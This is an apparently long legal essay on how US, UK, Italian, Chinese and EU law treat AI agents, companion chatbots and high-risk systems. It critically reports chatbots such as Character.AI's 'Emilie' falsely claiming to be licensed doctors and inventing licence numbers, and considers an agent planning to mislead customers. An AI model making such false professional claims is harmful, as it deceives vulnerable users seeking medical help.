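Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a toaster for under $40, and it orders three at $90 each. The seller will say that the order is hers. The model law lets people undo certain mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, for example when a website gives them no chance to correct an order. It does not cover a mistake by the shopper's own software. Ordinary contract law might help her if the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. Otherwise she would have to rely on the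 shop's returns policy or complain to the agent's vendor, whose terms of use may limit what she can recover.

The tool label is worse for her here than the agent label would be. If she had sent a human agent with the same instructions, she could argue that he had no authority to spend $90, though she would still lose if she had given the seller reason to think that he did, perhaps by letting him use her account. Someone who uses a tool can't make that argument, because no one thinks of a tool as having authority. But E-SIGN's word "attributable" gives judges some room to treat an instruction like hers as a limit.

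### Autonomy as a defence, and personhood

California law would now bar Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute does not make anyone liable. Plaintiffs must still prove their case, and defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A company that cannot argue that the system acted on its own can therefore still argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted the harm. Judges will have to separate these two arguments, which can be hard because evidence that an agent behaves in surprising ways supports both.

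The law's phrase "developed, modified, or used" covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the shop that installs it. None of these parties can defend itself by blaming the software, though each can still argue that another party is responsible.

If a company could register its AI agent as a legal person, it might give the agent no assets and leave anyone harmed with only the agent to sue. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 closed off this more remote possibility by passing laws that deny AI legal personhood. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and to parts of the natural environment. In 2017, by contrast, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause, but the Commission never proposed it.

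The argument for AI personhood is serious. A corporation is also an artificial person, and legislators could require an AI with that status to hold insurance or a fund to pay its victims. But they could instead require the company behind the AI to hold the insurance, without creating a new person who might take the blame for it. Bans on AI personhood may also achieve less than they appear to. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that existing business law may allow software to control a limited liability company, which is already a legal person. Refusing personhood to the software would not necessarily prevent that.

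### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

These cases and statutes mostly keep the software from being a party, but they do not explain how to apply laws that depend on what somebody intended. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed while his disparate impact claims survived. Robby Starbuck has to show that people at Google knew about falsehoods that no person wrote. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, offer a general answer in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024).

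Ayres and Balkin call AI programs agents without assuming that they have minds. On their account, the programs act on behalf of people and companies and create risks for others, but have no intentions of their own. If liability depends on intention, a company could reduce its legal exposure by replacing an employee with a program. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would have the law either treat the program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions, as the law sometimes does with people, or apply objective standards that do not depend on intention, such as negligence or strict liability.

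Whether a system is classified as a tool or an agent, the people and companies who design, deploy and use it are held responsible. In defamation cases, Ayres and Balkin would look at whether a company took reasonable steps in design and training to reduce false statements, and in copyright cases, at its precautions against infringing output. *Mobley* shows how this can work, because liability under disparate impact law already depends on effects.

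One objection is that the premise that AI systems lack intentions may not last. A modern AI agent can write out a step-by-step plan and change course when something blocks it. If the plan includes misleading a customer, a court that assumes the agent had no intention will ignore the best evidence of what went wrong. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues instead that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons, and that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. A court could then ask whether the agent had broken a legal duty, much as it asks about an employee.

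Ayres and Balkin can reply that their argument does not depend on what goes on inside the program. A written plan to mislead would still be evidence that the company had released a dangerous system, and the company would still have to pay. This reply works well for compensation, but it is less satisfying where the law treats deliberate wrongs more severely than careless ones, as it does with fraud and punitive damages. An objective standard puts an agent that follows a plan to deceive customers in the same class as one that makes mistakes.

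Their approach also has a constitutional limit. Public figures who sue for defamation must prove actual malice, and a state cannot replace that with a test of reasonable care. A court could still ask whether the people who released or kept running a system were reckless. Starbuck is pursuing a similar theory against Google.

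## Fictional characters and companion chatbots

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. A chatbot that plays a character can also give wrong information about itself, for instance by claiming to be a doctor. The company that runs it may argue that the character is fictional and that nobody should take its words as fact. But calling the chatbot a character can also count against the company, because California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, and a persona that users return to every night is the kind of product those laws address.

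### The psychiatrist on Character.AI

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a department investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a Character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication would help him, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

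Emilie also claimed that it had studied at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in Britain. When asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said it was and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April 2026 users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

On May 1 the Department and the State Board of Medicine asked the state's Commonwealth Court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine unlawfully. Pennsylvania had no chatbot law (Spotlight PA, 2026), so the state used its Medical Practice Act, which forbids "any person" to practise medicine or offer to practise it without a licence. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Act also covers anyone who claims, by title or otherwise, to be authorised to practise. The state therefore does not have to show that Emilie treated anybody. The Act also lets the board seek an injunction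 without proof that anyone was injured.

The petition accuses the company, not the chatbot, of practising medicine, on the ground that the company allows a Character to pass itself off as a doctor. An early report carried by WTOP (2026) suggested that the suit could raise the question of whether AI can practise medicine or only repeats material from the internet. The state may not need to settle that question, because falsely claiming to hold a licence is enough to violate the Act.

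It is harder to say who made the claim. Dechert (2026), another law firm, describes Emilie as a user-created character, so Section 230 might cover the words "Doctor of psychiatry", but probably not the licence number, which the model made up in reply to the investigator.

The company does not comment on pending lawsuits, but it gave reporters a statement, which Downard (2026) quotes in *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations*. The statement calls the Characters "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". Every chat carries a notice that the Character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. Other notices warn users not to rely on Characters for professional advice.

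The case was still pending when Cooley wrote about it in late June, and no ruling had appeared by early December. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October, which normally freezes lawsuits against a company. Governments enforcing their regulations are exempt from the freeze, and that exemption probably covers a request for a court order to stop the fake credentials.

### A character that contradicts its disclaimer

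According to Dechert, the company argues that users who know an exchange is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That might be a defence to a claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada, but a licensing board does not have to prove reliance.

The company could still use the notices to argue that a reasonable person looking at the whole screen would not think anybody was claiming to be a doctor. An actor who plays a surgeon on television is not practising medicine, even if the script has him recite a licence number. The investigator had also picked a Character whose description cast the investigator as the patient, which sounds like an invitation to role-play.

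If a visitor to an immersive theatre show felt ill, took the actor playing the doctor aside and asked whether he was really licensed, a decent actor would drop the role. When asked much the same question, the chatbot Emilie replied, "yes… I actually am licensed in PA". That reply contradicted the notice at the edge of the screen, and it was the reply that answered the user's question. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, holds that a disclaimer can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one. Its view does not bind a Pennsylvania court, but the reasoning applies readily here.

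The company can fairly reply that its system can't always distinguish a sincere question from a line in a scene. The investigator was presumably playing a part when he described his symptoms. A chatbot that broke off whenever a story touched on illness would be of little use for fiction.

A test by the news organisation Spotlight PA suggests that the problem of chatbots posing as doctors is concentrated in character and companion apps. In *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) reports that a journalist gave chatbots a list of invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave its number as 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test.

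This was one newsroom's test, and for some of the bots the journalist had written the doctor's role himself. Replika's character at first declined to give advice and referred him to a healthcare provider. It gave a false licence number only after he told it that it was a doctor. The journalist is therefore partly responsible for that result, unlike the investigator who found Emilie through a search box. Even so, the results for the general assistants show that a company can train or instruct a model not to invent a medical licence. Blocking invented licence numbers would take very little away from a story.

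Kindroid told Spotlight PA that when a user asks a character set up as a physician for a licence number, the model makes up a plausible one to fit the role, as it would make up a patient's history. It never checks the medical board's register. This describes the technology accurately, but it hardly supports the disclaimer, because it means the model will produce whatever credentials the role calls for.

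Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she doubted the warnings reached users, who ask chatbots about their symptoms much as they ask Google. Someone who is depressed at two in the morning reads a warning differently from the journalist in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Cooley says a disclaimer may even hurt a company by showing that it knew about the law.

Calling a bot a character may not exempt it from federal medical device law if it diagnoses people. A product counts as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it for diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from the product's design, advertising and actual use, and does not have to accept the maker's own description. Cooley attributes most of the enforcement so far to state attorneys general, not the FDA.

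Character Technologies could also argue that a Character's words are protected expression. The state's best answer is the long history of medical licensing. The Third Circuit relied on that history when it upheld a New Jersey rule that out-of-state doctors need a state licence to see patients by video. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*, the judges held that the rule did not trigger strict First Amendment scrutiny. But that case involved real doctors and real patients, so it helps Pennsylvania only if the court first decides that what Emilie did was closer to medicine than to drama.

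### Laws on titles and therapy

Some legislatures have acted before courts settle what a character may claim. Delaware now bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". The ban applies to the software, so enforcing it will mean finding a company or person responsible for the title's use. California's AB 489, passed in 2025, avoids that difficulty by applying the state's existing bans on false medical titles to whoever develops or deploys the AI.

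In New York, the state senate passed S7263A on May 26, 2026, and Dechert reported that the bill was awaiting action in the Assembly. Under the bill, chatbot operators could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine, which would remove the main defence in the Emilie case. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day.

Seven states have gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their rules differ. Illinois forbids anyone to provide therapy through AI unless a licensed professional is conducting it, so an Emilie that worked through a patient's depression week after week could put its company in breach even if it never used a title. Nevada's law is partly about how a system is described. It forbids a company to represent that its system,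 or an avatar of the system, is a therapist or a doctor, so an Emilie that used either title could put its company in breach without offering any therapy.

Utah has negotiated an agreement with the company behind ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot, under which the company follows certain terms in exchange for more flexible regulation.

### California's definition of a companion chatbot

When Spotlight PA asked Replika about the false licence number, the company replied that it had never offered a medical service and that users come to Replika "to talk through what's going on in their lives". That is a sensible answer to a medical board, but it comes close to admitting that Replika is a companion chatbot under California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025 and which took effect in January 2026.

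The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A system only has to be capable of filling this role, regardless of its marketing or intended purpose. The definition then mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations, but introduces them with the words "including by". A court could read them as requirements or as examples, and its reading may determine whether the law covers a chatbot that keeps no memory of users between conversations.

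The statute has three exclusions, all fairly tight:

- a bot used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- a character in a video game that can only give replies related to the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or keep up a conversation about anything else
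- a stand-alone voice-controlled speaker that does not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions

An operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available in California, must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The operator must also publish the protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often it referred users to a crisis line.

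SB 243 adds duties toward users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and against messages telling them to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not require operators to check anyone's age, so these duties do not cover minors whose age the operator does not know.

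Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A family in Megan Garcia's position could bring this claim alongside product liability and negligence claims, since SB 243 leaves a company's other legal duties in place. For the SB 243 claim, the judge would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product before ruling that an operator had no suicide protocol.

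SB 243's notice requirement has the same weakness as Character Technologies' disclaimers. The operator must state that the chatbot is artificial, but the law does not expressly forbid the chatbot from denying it in the next message.

### Three products under SB 243

A blacksmith in a fantasy game might use a language model to talk to players about the swords he sells and rumours of a dragon. If the developers have limited him to those subjects, he falls within the video game exclusion. If an update then lets players chat to him about anything, the exclusion no longer applies, because he can now keep up a conversation unrelated to the game. If a teenager tells him about her parents' divorce and he remembers it the next evening, he fits the definition about as well as any Character on Character.AI does.

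The blacksmith could lose the exclusion even if all his replies relate to the game. If the writers gave him a brother who took his own life and let players ask about it, the character would be discussing suicide, which the exclusion does not allow. The developers would then have to argue that he does not meet users' social needs.

A clothing shop's assistant that answers questions about sizes and returns is also excluded, as customer service. The exclusion covers bots "used only" for the listed purposes, so it no longer applies if the shop makes the assistant friendlier and it starts asking customers how the first date they bought a dress for went. The assistant may fall outside the exclusion even without that change, because a lonely customer who talks to it at night is arguably already using it for something other than customer service.

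A general chatbot helps with spreadsheets and cover letters, but it will also discuss a break-up, and its memory lets it return to the subject a month later. CalMatters (2025) reported that SB 243 applies to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Calling the product a productivity tool would not change that, because people also use it for other things. The company could keep a version outside the law by restricting it to a firm's own documents and selling it to that firm for research. Removing only the memory would help less, because the law's definition of a companion chatbot may not require a lasting relationship.

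In each case the product kept its name, but a topic restriction, a stored fact or a friendly question changed its legal category. An engineer could add any of these in an afternoon without consulting a lawyer.

### New York, Congress and China

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 and New York's S-3008C as two of the first companion chatbot laws, and California's as the first with protections tailored to minors. Other governments define the regulated category differently.

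| Law | What brings a chatbot under it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | It is capable of meeting a user's social needs | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, S-3008C | Its design simulates a lasting relationship, using memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal conversation | In force since November 2025 |
| GUARD Act (US Congress) | Its design encourages simulated friendship, companionship or therapy | A proposal; introduced in October 2025 |
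| China's measures on human-like interactive AI | It simulates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally | Published as a draft in December 2025 |

New York's definition is narrower than California's because a chatbot must have all three features. The general chatbot with a memory would probably fall outside it if it never asked about a user's feelings unprompted, but the shop assistant that asks about the date might be covered. New York also excludes systems that a company has "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. Because marketing is part of that test, a productivity label could help a company in New York, though it does nothing in California. Companies must have a crisis protocol and remind users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. Only the attorney general can enforce these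 duties, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had earlier tried to exclude AI from Section 230, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. Chatbots would also have to disclose regularly that they are not human and have no professional credentials, which addresses the Emilie problem more directly than SB 243 does. Downard described a bill of this kind as still before Congress in May 2026. The definition of a companion would matter much more under the GUARD Act than under California's law, because a company that misclassified its chatbot would be offering minors a banned product rather than omitting some notices and a protocol.

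China's internet regulator accepted public comments on its draft rules until January 25, 2026, and the wording may have changed since. The draft covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and way of speaking and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation, which goes well beyond the crisis line referral that California requires.

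### Britain's gap and Italy's fine

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers only some companion chatbots. It applies mainly to services where users encounter each other's content, to search engines and to pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, has explained that this includes a chatbot if users can share its output or their own characters with each other, or if it searches several websites. The Act therefore covers a site like Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to talk to. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, searches nothing and produces no pornography, even if its conversations are identical to those on Character.AI.

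In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised pictures that Grok had posted there, but concluded that the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok service created such images. In February the government announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties cover material that is already criminal, so they would not by themselves require a lawful but manipulative companion chatbot to remind a teenager to take a break.

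Italy has regulated the companion chatbot Replika under general data protection law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority objected that Replika had no age checks, although it could affect the moods of children and emotionally fragile people, and that Luka had no valid legal basis for using users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Data protection law applies to anyone who processes personal data, and a companion that remembers its user almost inevitably does so. The authority therefore had jurisdiction whether Replika was a friend, a fictional character or a wellness app.

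### Too broad or too weak

While SB 243 was still a bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned companies that it could cover assistants with a mainly commercial purpose if people could also use them for companionship. The firm gave the example of "study buddy" bots on education sites, which encourage students and keep up a conversation with them. A small firm that sells lessons might therefore have to report to the Office of Suicide Prevention.

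The law places a light burden on a tutoring company whose bot counts as a companion chatbot. The company has to make clear that the bot is a bot, remind children to take breaks, and have a plan for responding to a student who writes that she wants to die. A human tutor who noticed such a message would be expected to act on it, and a bot that builds an attachment with students is more likely than most software to receive one. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), describes the aim as reducing the risk of emotional manipulation, which comes from what a system can do, whatever purpose it is sold for.

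Children's advocates made the opposite complaint. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry pressure, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. Both complaints have some merit, because the Legislature combined a wide definition with light duties. That combination is defensible only as long as the duties stay light.

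The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), a stricter bill, would have forbidden companies to offer children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexual exchanges. Newsom vetoed it because he feared that its broad restrictions could end up barring minors from chatbots entirely. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, answered in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it was aimed at the most harmful features and would still have allowed educational tools. Newsom's concern was reasonable given the bill's wording, because a general model can foreseeably produce almost any kind of content if a user tries hard enough.

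California has since added to the duties. On August 31, 2026, the Legislature passed SB 1119, which its supporters call Adam's Law. The bill amends the section containing SB 243's rules on notices, suicide protocols and minors, and adds a new chapter on children's safety (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Ten days later, Newsom signed a set of children's online safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). SB 1119 does not amend the section that defines a companion chatbot, so the algebra tutor may face stricter rules under a definition that lawmakers wrote when fewer duties depended on it.

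The objection that SB 243 burdens fiction is harder to answer. The law's required notice that a character is artificial does little harm to a story. But SB 243 also requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", with no exception for drama, so a chatbot playing Juliet for a literature class would have trouble performing her suicide. Defenders of the law can reply that a company's protocol could treat a scene from Shakespeare differently from a message about the user's own life. Critics of Character Technologies would add that the boy in Florida also appeared to be taking part in a story, so an exception for fiction might have covered his conversations too.

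If a company challenges the law on free speech grounds, the protocol is the part most at risk, because it governs what a chatbot may write, not just what its operator must disclose. The Legislature made the law's provisions severable, so a court could strike down the protocol and leave the notices and the right to sue in place.

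## Risk classes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 usually bases a system's risk class on the use its maker intended, whereas California's SB 243 covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs, regardless of its maker's intent. The AI Act imposes almost no duties on software that ranks films for a streaming service, but it classifies similar software that ranks job applicants as high-risk.

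Most of the duties fall on the provider, which places an AI system on the market under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has lighter duties. A company in Workday's position would normally be a provider, and the employers who bought its software would be deployers, so a European regulator could pursue both without deciding whether the company was the employers' agent.

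### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider states in its own materials, including the context and conditions of use. The provider must determine the system's risk class from this purpose before selling it. Words such as "tool" and "assistant" have little effect on the class because, unlike "shortlists your best candidates", they do not describe a use.

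The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interprets the definition strictly for products sold for general use. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. For example, if a chatbot company's terms forbid hiring decisions but its website features a recruiter who used the chatbot to get through 400 CVs in an afternoon, hiring would be part of the chatbot's intended purpose under the guidelines.

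A provider could contest this in court. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, so a use does not become intended just because the provider could foresee it. The Commission's best answer is probably that a provider specifies a use when it could easily have ruled that use out but chose to advertise the product for everything. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version, which had not been published by early December.

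### Classes, fines and dates

To fall under the Act, software must be an AI system under Article 3(1), meaning a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by date of birth does not infer anything, so it falls outside the Act. The definition covers chatbots, image generators and software agents without distinguishing between them.

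| Class | Main duties | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice (Article 5) | Nobody may sell or use the system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | February 2025; newest ban, December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk system (Article 6) | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, assessment before sale | €15 million or 3% | December 2, 2027 for uses in Annex III; August 2, 2028 for products in Annex I |
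| System with transparency duties (Article 50) | Tell people about the AI; mark synthetic content | €15 million or 3% | August 2, 2026; marking by older systems, December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose model (Chapter V) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; safety duties for the most capable models | €15 million or 3% | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Everything else | No duties specific to the class | None | |

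Each maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, though for most of these fines small firms face the lower one. A system can belong to more than one class, so a high-risk chatbot that interviews job applicants also has to make clear that it is not a person.

Several of these dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act before its main rules applied. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to show compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. They had published one of the standards by October 2026. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six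 days before the rules for hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

### Banned practices

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Two of the nine matter most for chatbots.

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely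 to cause significant harm.

Both bans apply if the distortion was the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to hurt anyone. Calling the product a game or a story does not exempt it. The regulator must still prove every other element. For example, a European regulator could try to apply the ban on exploiting a child's age to the messages that Megan Garcia's son received, but would have to connect them to the harm, much as Garcia would have had to do at trial.

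The Omnibus added the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Commission's example is the "nudification" app. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, cites the new provisions as Articles 5(ba) and 5(bb), in force since December 2. A regulator enforcing them would not have to decide whose content an image is, the question that complicates the Grok lawsuits in California.

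### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The Omnibus narrowed this route slightly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved machinery to a part of Annex I with fewer AI Act obligations. It also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law already contains equivalent ones.

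Article 6(2) covers only the specific uses that Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission, a system that helps an accounting firm spot money laundering to meet the firm's own legal duties is not a law-enforcement system, because the firm is acting for itself and not for the police.

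The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks for as long as the system is in use, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, build in human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. It must also have the system assessed against these requirements before selling it, and for nearly all the uses in Annex III it carries out the assessment itself. Deployers must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that compliance costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

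At the first step, the Commission gives no weight to vendors' frequent argument that their software only assists a person who makes the decision, because a human reviewer does not change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding it cannot take a system out of that class.

### The exemption for minor tasks

The tool label has some force in Article 6(3), although the word does not appear there. A system with a use in Annex III escapes the high-risk class if its provider intends it to do one of four things:

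- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A system may sort school applications by the grade the child is applying for, or scan visa files, turn them into searchable text and mark exact duplicates. It may not label documents as "useful" or "less useful", because that is a judgment about the case. In a benefits office, showing the official the relevant law counts as preparatory work, but recommending an outcome does not.

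A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance, health or reliability. The Commission describes a system that checks a firm's recruitment decisions for departures from its usual pattern. The third condition allows this sort of quality control, but the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

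A provider that claims the exemption has to write down its reasons before sale, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. The provider then has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

### From file converter to ranker

Suppose a small company sells a program that opens applicants' CVs in any format and copies the names, degrees, employers and dates into a table. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that analyse and filter job applications. The company can claim the exemption for preparatory tasks in Article 6(3)(d). The draft guidelines give converting file formats, as this program does, and sorting degrees into standard categories as examples of such tasks, as long as the system gives nothing evaluative weight. The company documents its reasoning under Article 6(4) and registers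 the program.

The next version adds a "Fit" column that scores each candidate from 0 to 100 and lists the highest scores first. The program now evaluates candidates, so it falls under point 4(a) and loses the exemption. It also profiles them, which would rule out the exemption by itself. The Commission's test is only whether a system appreciably influences the decision, and a ranked list does that even if recruiters are free to ignore the score. The company can still call its product a CV converter, but its technical documentation will have to describe the new column, and that documentation also helps define the intended purpose.

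Selling the score as an optional module would do little to avoid the class. The Commission treats components that providers configure to work together as one system, so that companies can't escape the class by splitting up their software. The converter would also lose its exemption if its table were used in the ranking.

A less clear-cut version lists the candidates who match requirements the recruiter types in, such as a nursing degree and five years' experience. The program applies the recruiter's criteria, which would have helped a vendor under Judge Lin's reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday*. But the Commission classes a very similar sourcing tool as high-risk because the tool determines which people the recruiter sees.

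The same technology can fall outside the high-risk class when the applicant, rather than the employer, uses it. A program that compares a CV with a vacancy and suggests changes is not high-risk if only the applicant sees the suggestions, because the program is not used in the employer's selection process.

### When the customer becomes the provider

An employer can also turn somebody else's product into a ranker. Under Article 25(1)(c), a business takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A business also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

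An employer might buy access to a general chatbot, load 300 CVs and ask for the best ten. If the chatbot company has advertised its product for every office task, then on the Commission's reading it is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is a deployer. If the company has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the employer has changed the system's purpose and may become the provider itself. The chatbot company's marketing therefore helps determine which of them has the provider's duties.

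The employer would owe regulators technical documentation for a system it did not build. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Most employers in this position would do better to stop using the system this way. What counts as changing a system's purpose is less certain, because typing a request into a chat window is a smaller step than building a recruitment product on top of a model. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

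### Deepfakes in evidently fictional works

Article 50 contains four main transparency duties. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that machines can detect that it is AI-generated. Deployers of emotion recognition systems must tell the people exposed to them. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A related rule requires disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

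The Omnibus postponed the duty to mark output until December 2 for systems on the market before August 2, 2026, and left the other duties in Article 50 on their original schedule. The Commission has also produced guidelines on transparency, which the Croatian newspaper Poslovni dnevnik covered in *Nove smjernice EK o obvezama transparentnosti kod uvođenja AI sustava*.

The creative-work label reduces the disclosure duty in Article 50(4). If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional" or similar work, the deployer only has to disclose that such content exists, in a way that does not spoil the work. A director who recreates a dead president for a satirical film could presumably disclose this in the credits instead of in a caption on the footage. If someone posts the same scene as news footage, the full duty applies, because the clip is no longer evidently satirical.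 The word "evidently" makes the test depend on what the audience can see, so an artist's private intention would not be enough.

The concession for art in Article 50(4) covers only deepfakes, and it lightens only the director's duty to disclose them. The company that supplied the video generator must still mark the output. A chatbot company in Europe could not invoke the concession by arguing that its characters are fictional, as Character Technologies did in Florida, because the duty to tell users that they are talking to AI has no exception for fiction.

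### A companion app

The Act has no class for characters. A companion app that chats by text, remembers its user and asks how her day went is an AI system under Article 3(1). None of the eight areas in Annex III covers companionship, and the European Commission confirms that the Act does not specifically class language-based social companions as high-risk. The company must tell users that the companion is AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark its output as AI-generated. A text-only companion that does not manipulate users has fewer duties under the Act than under California's SB 243, because the Act does not require SB 243's suicide protocol or reminders for minors.

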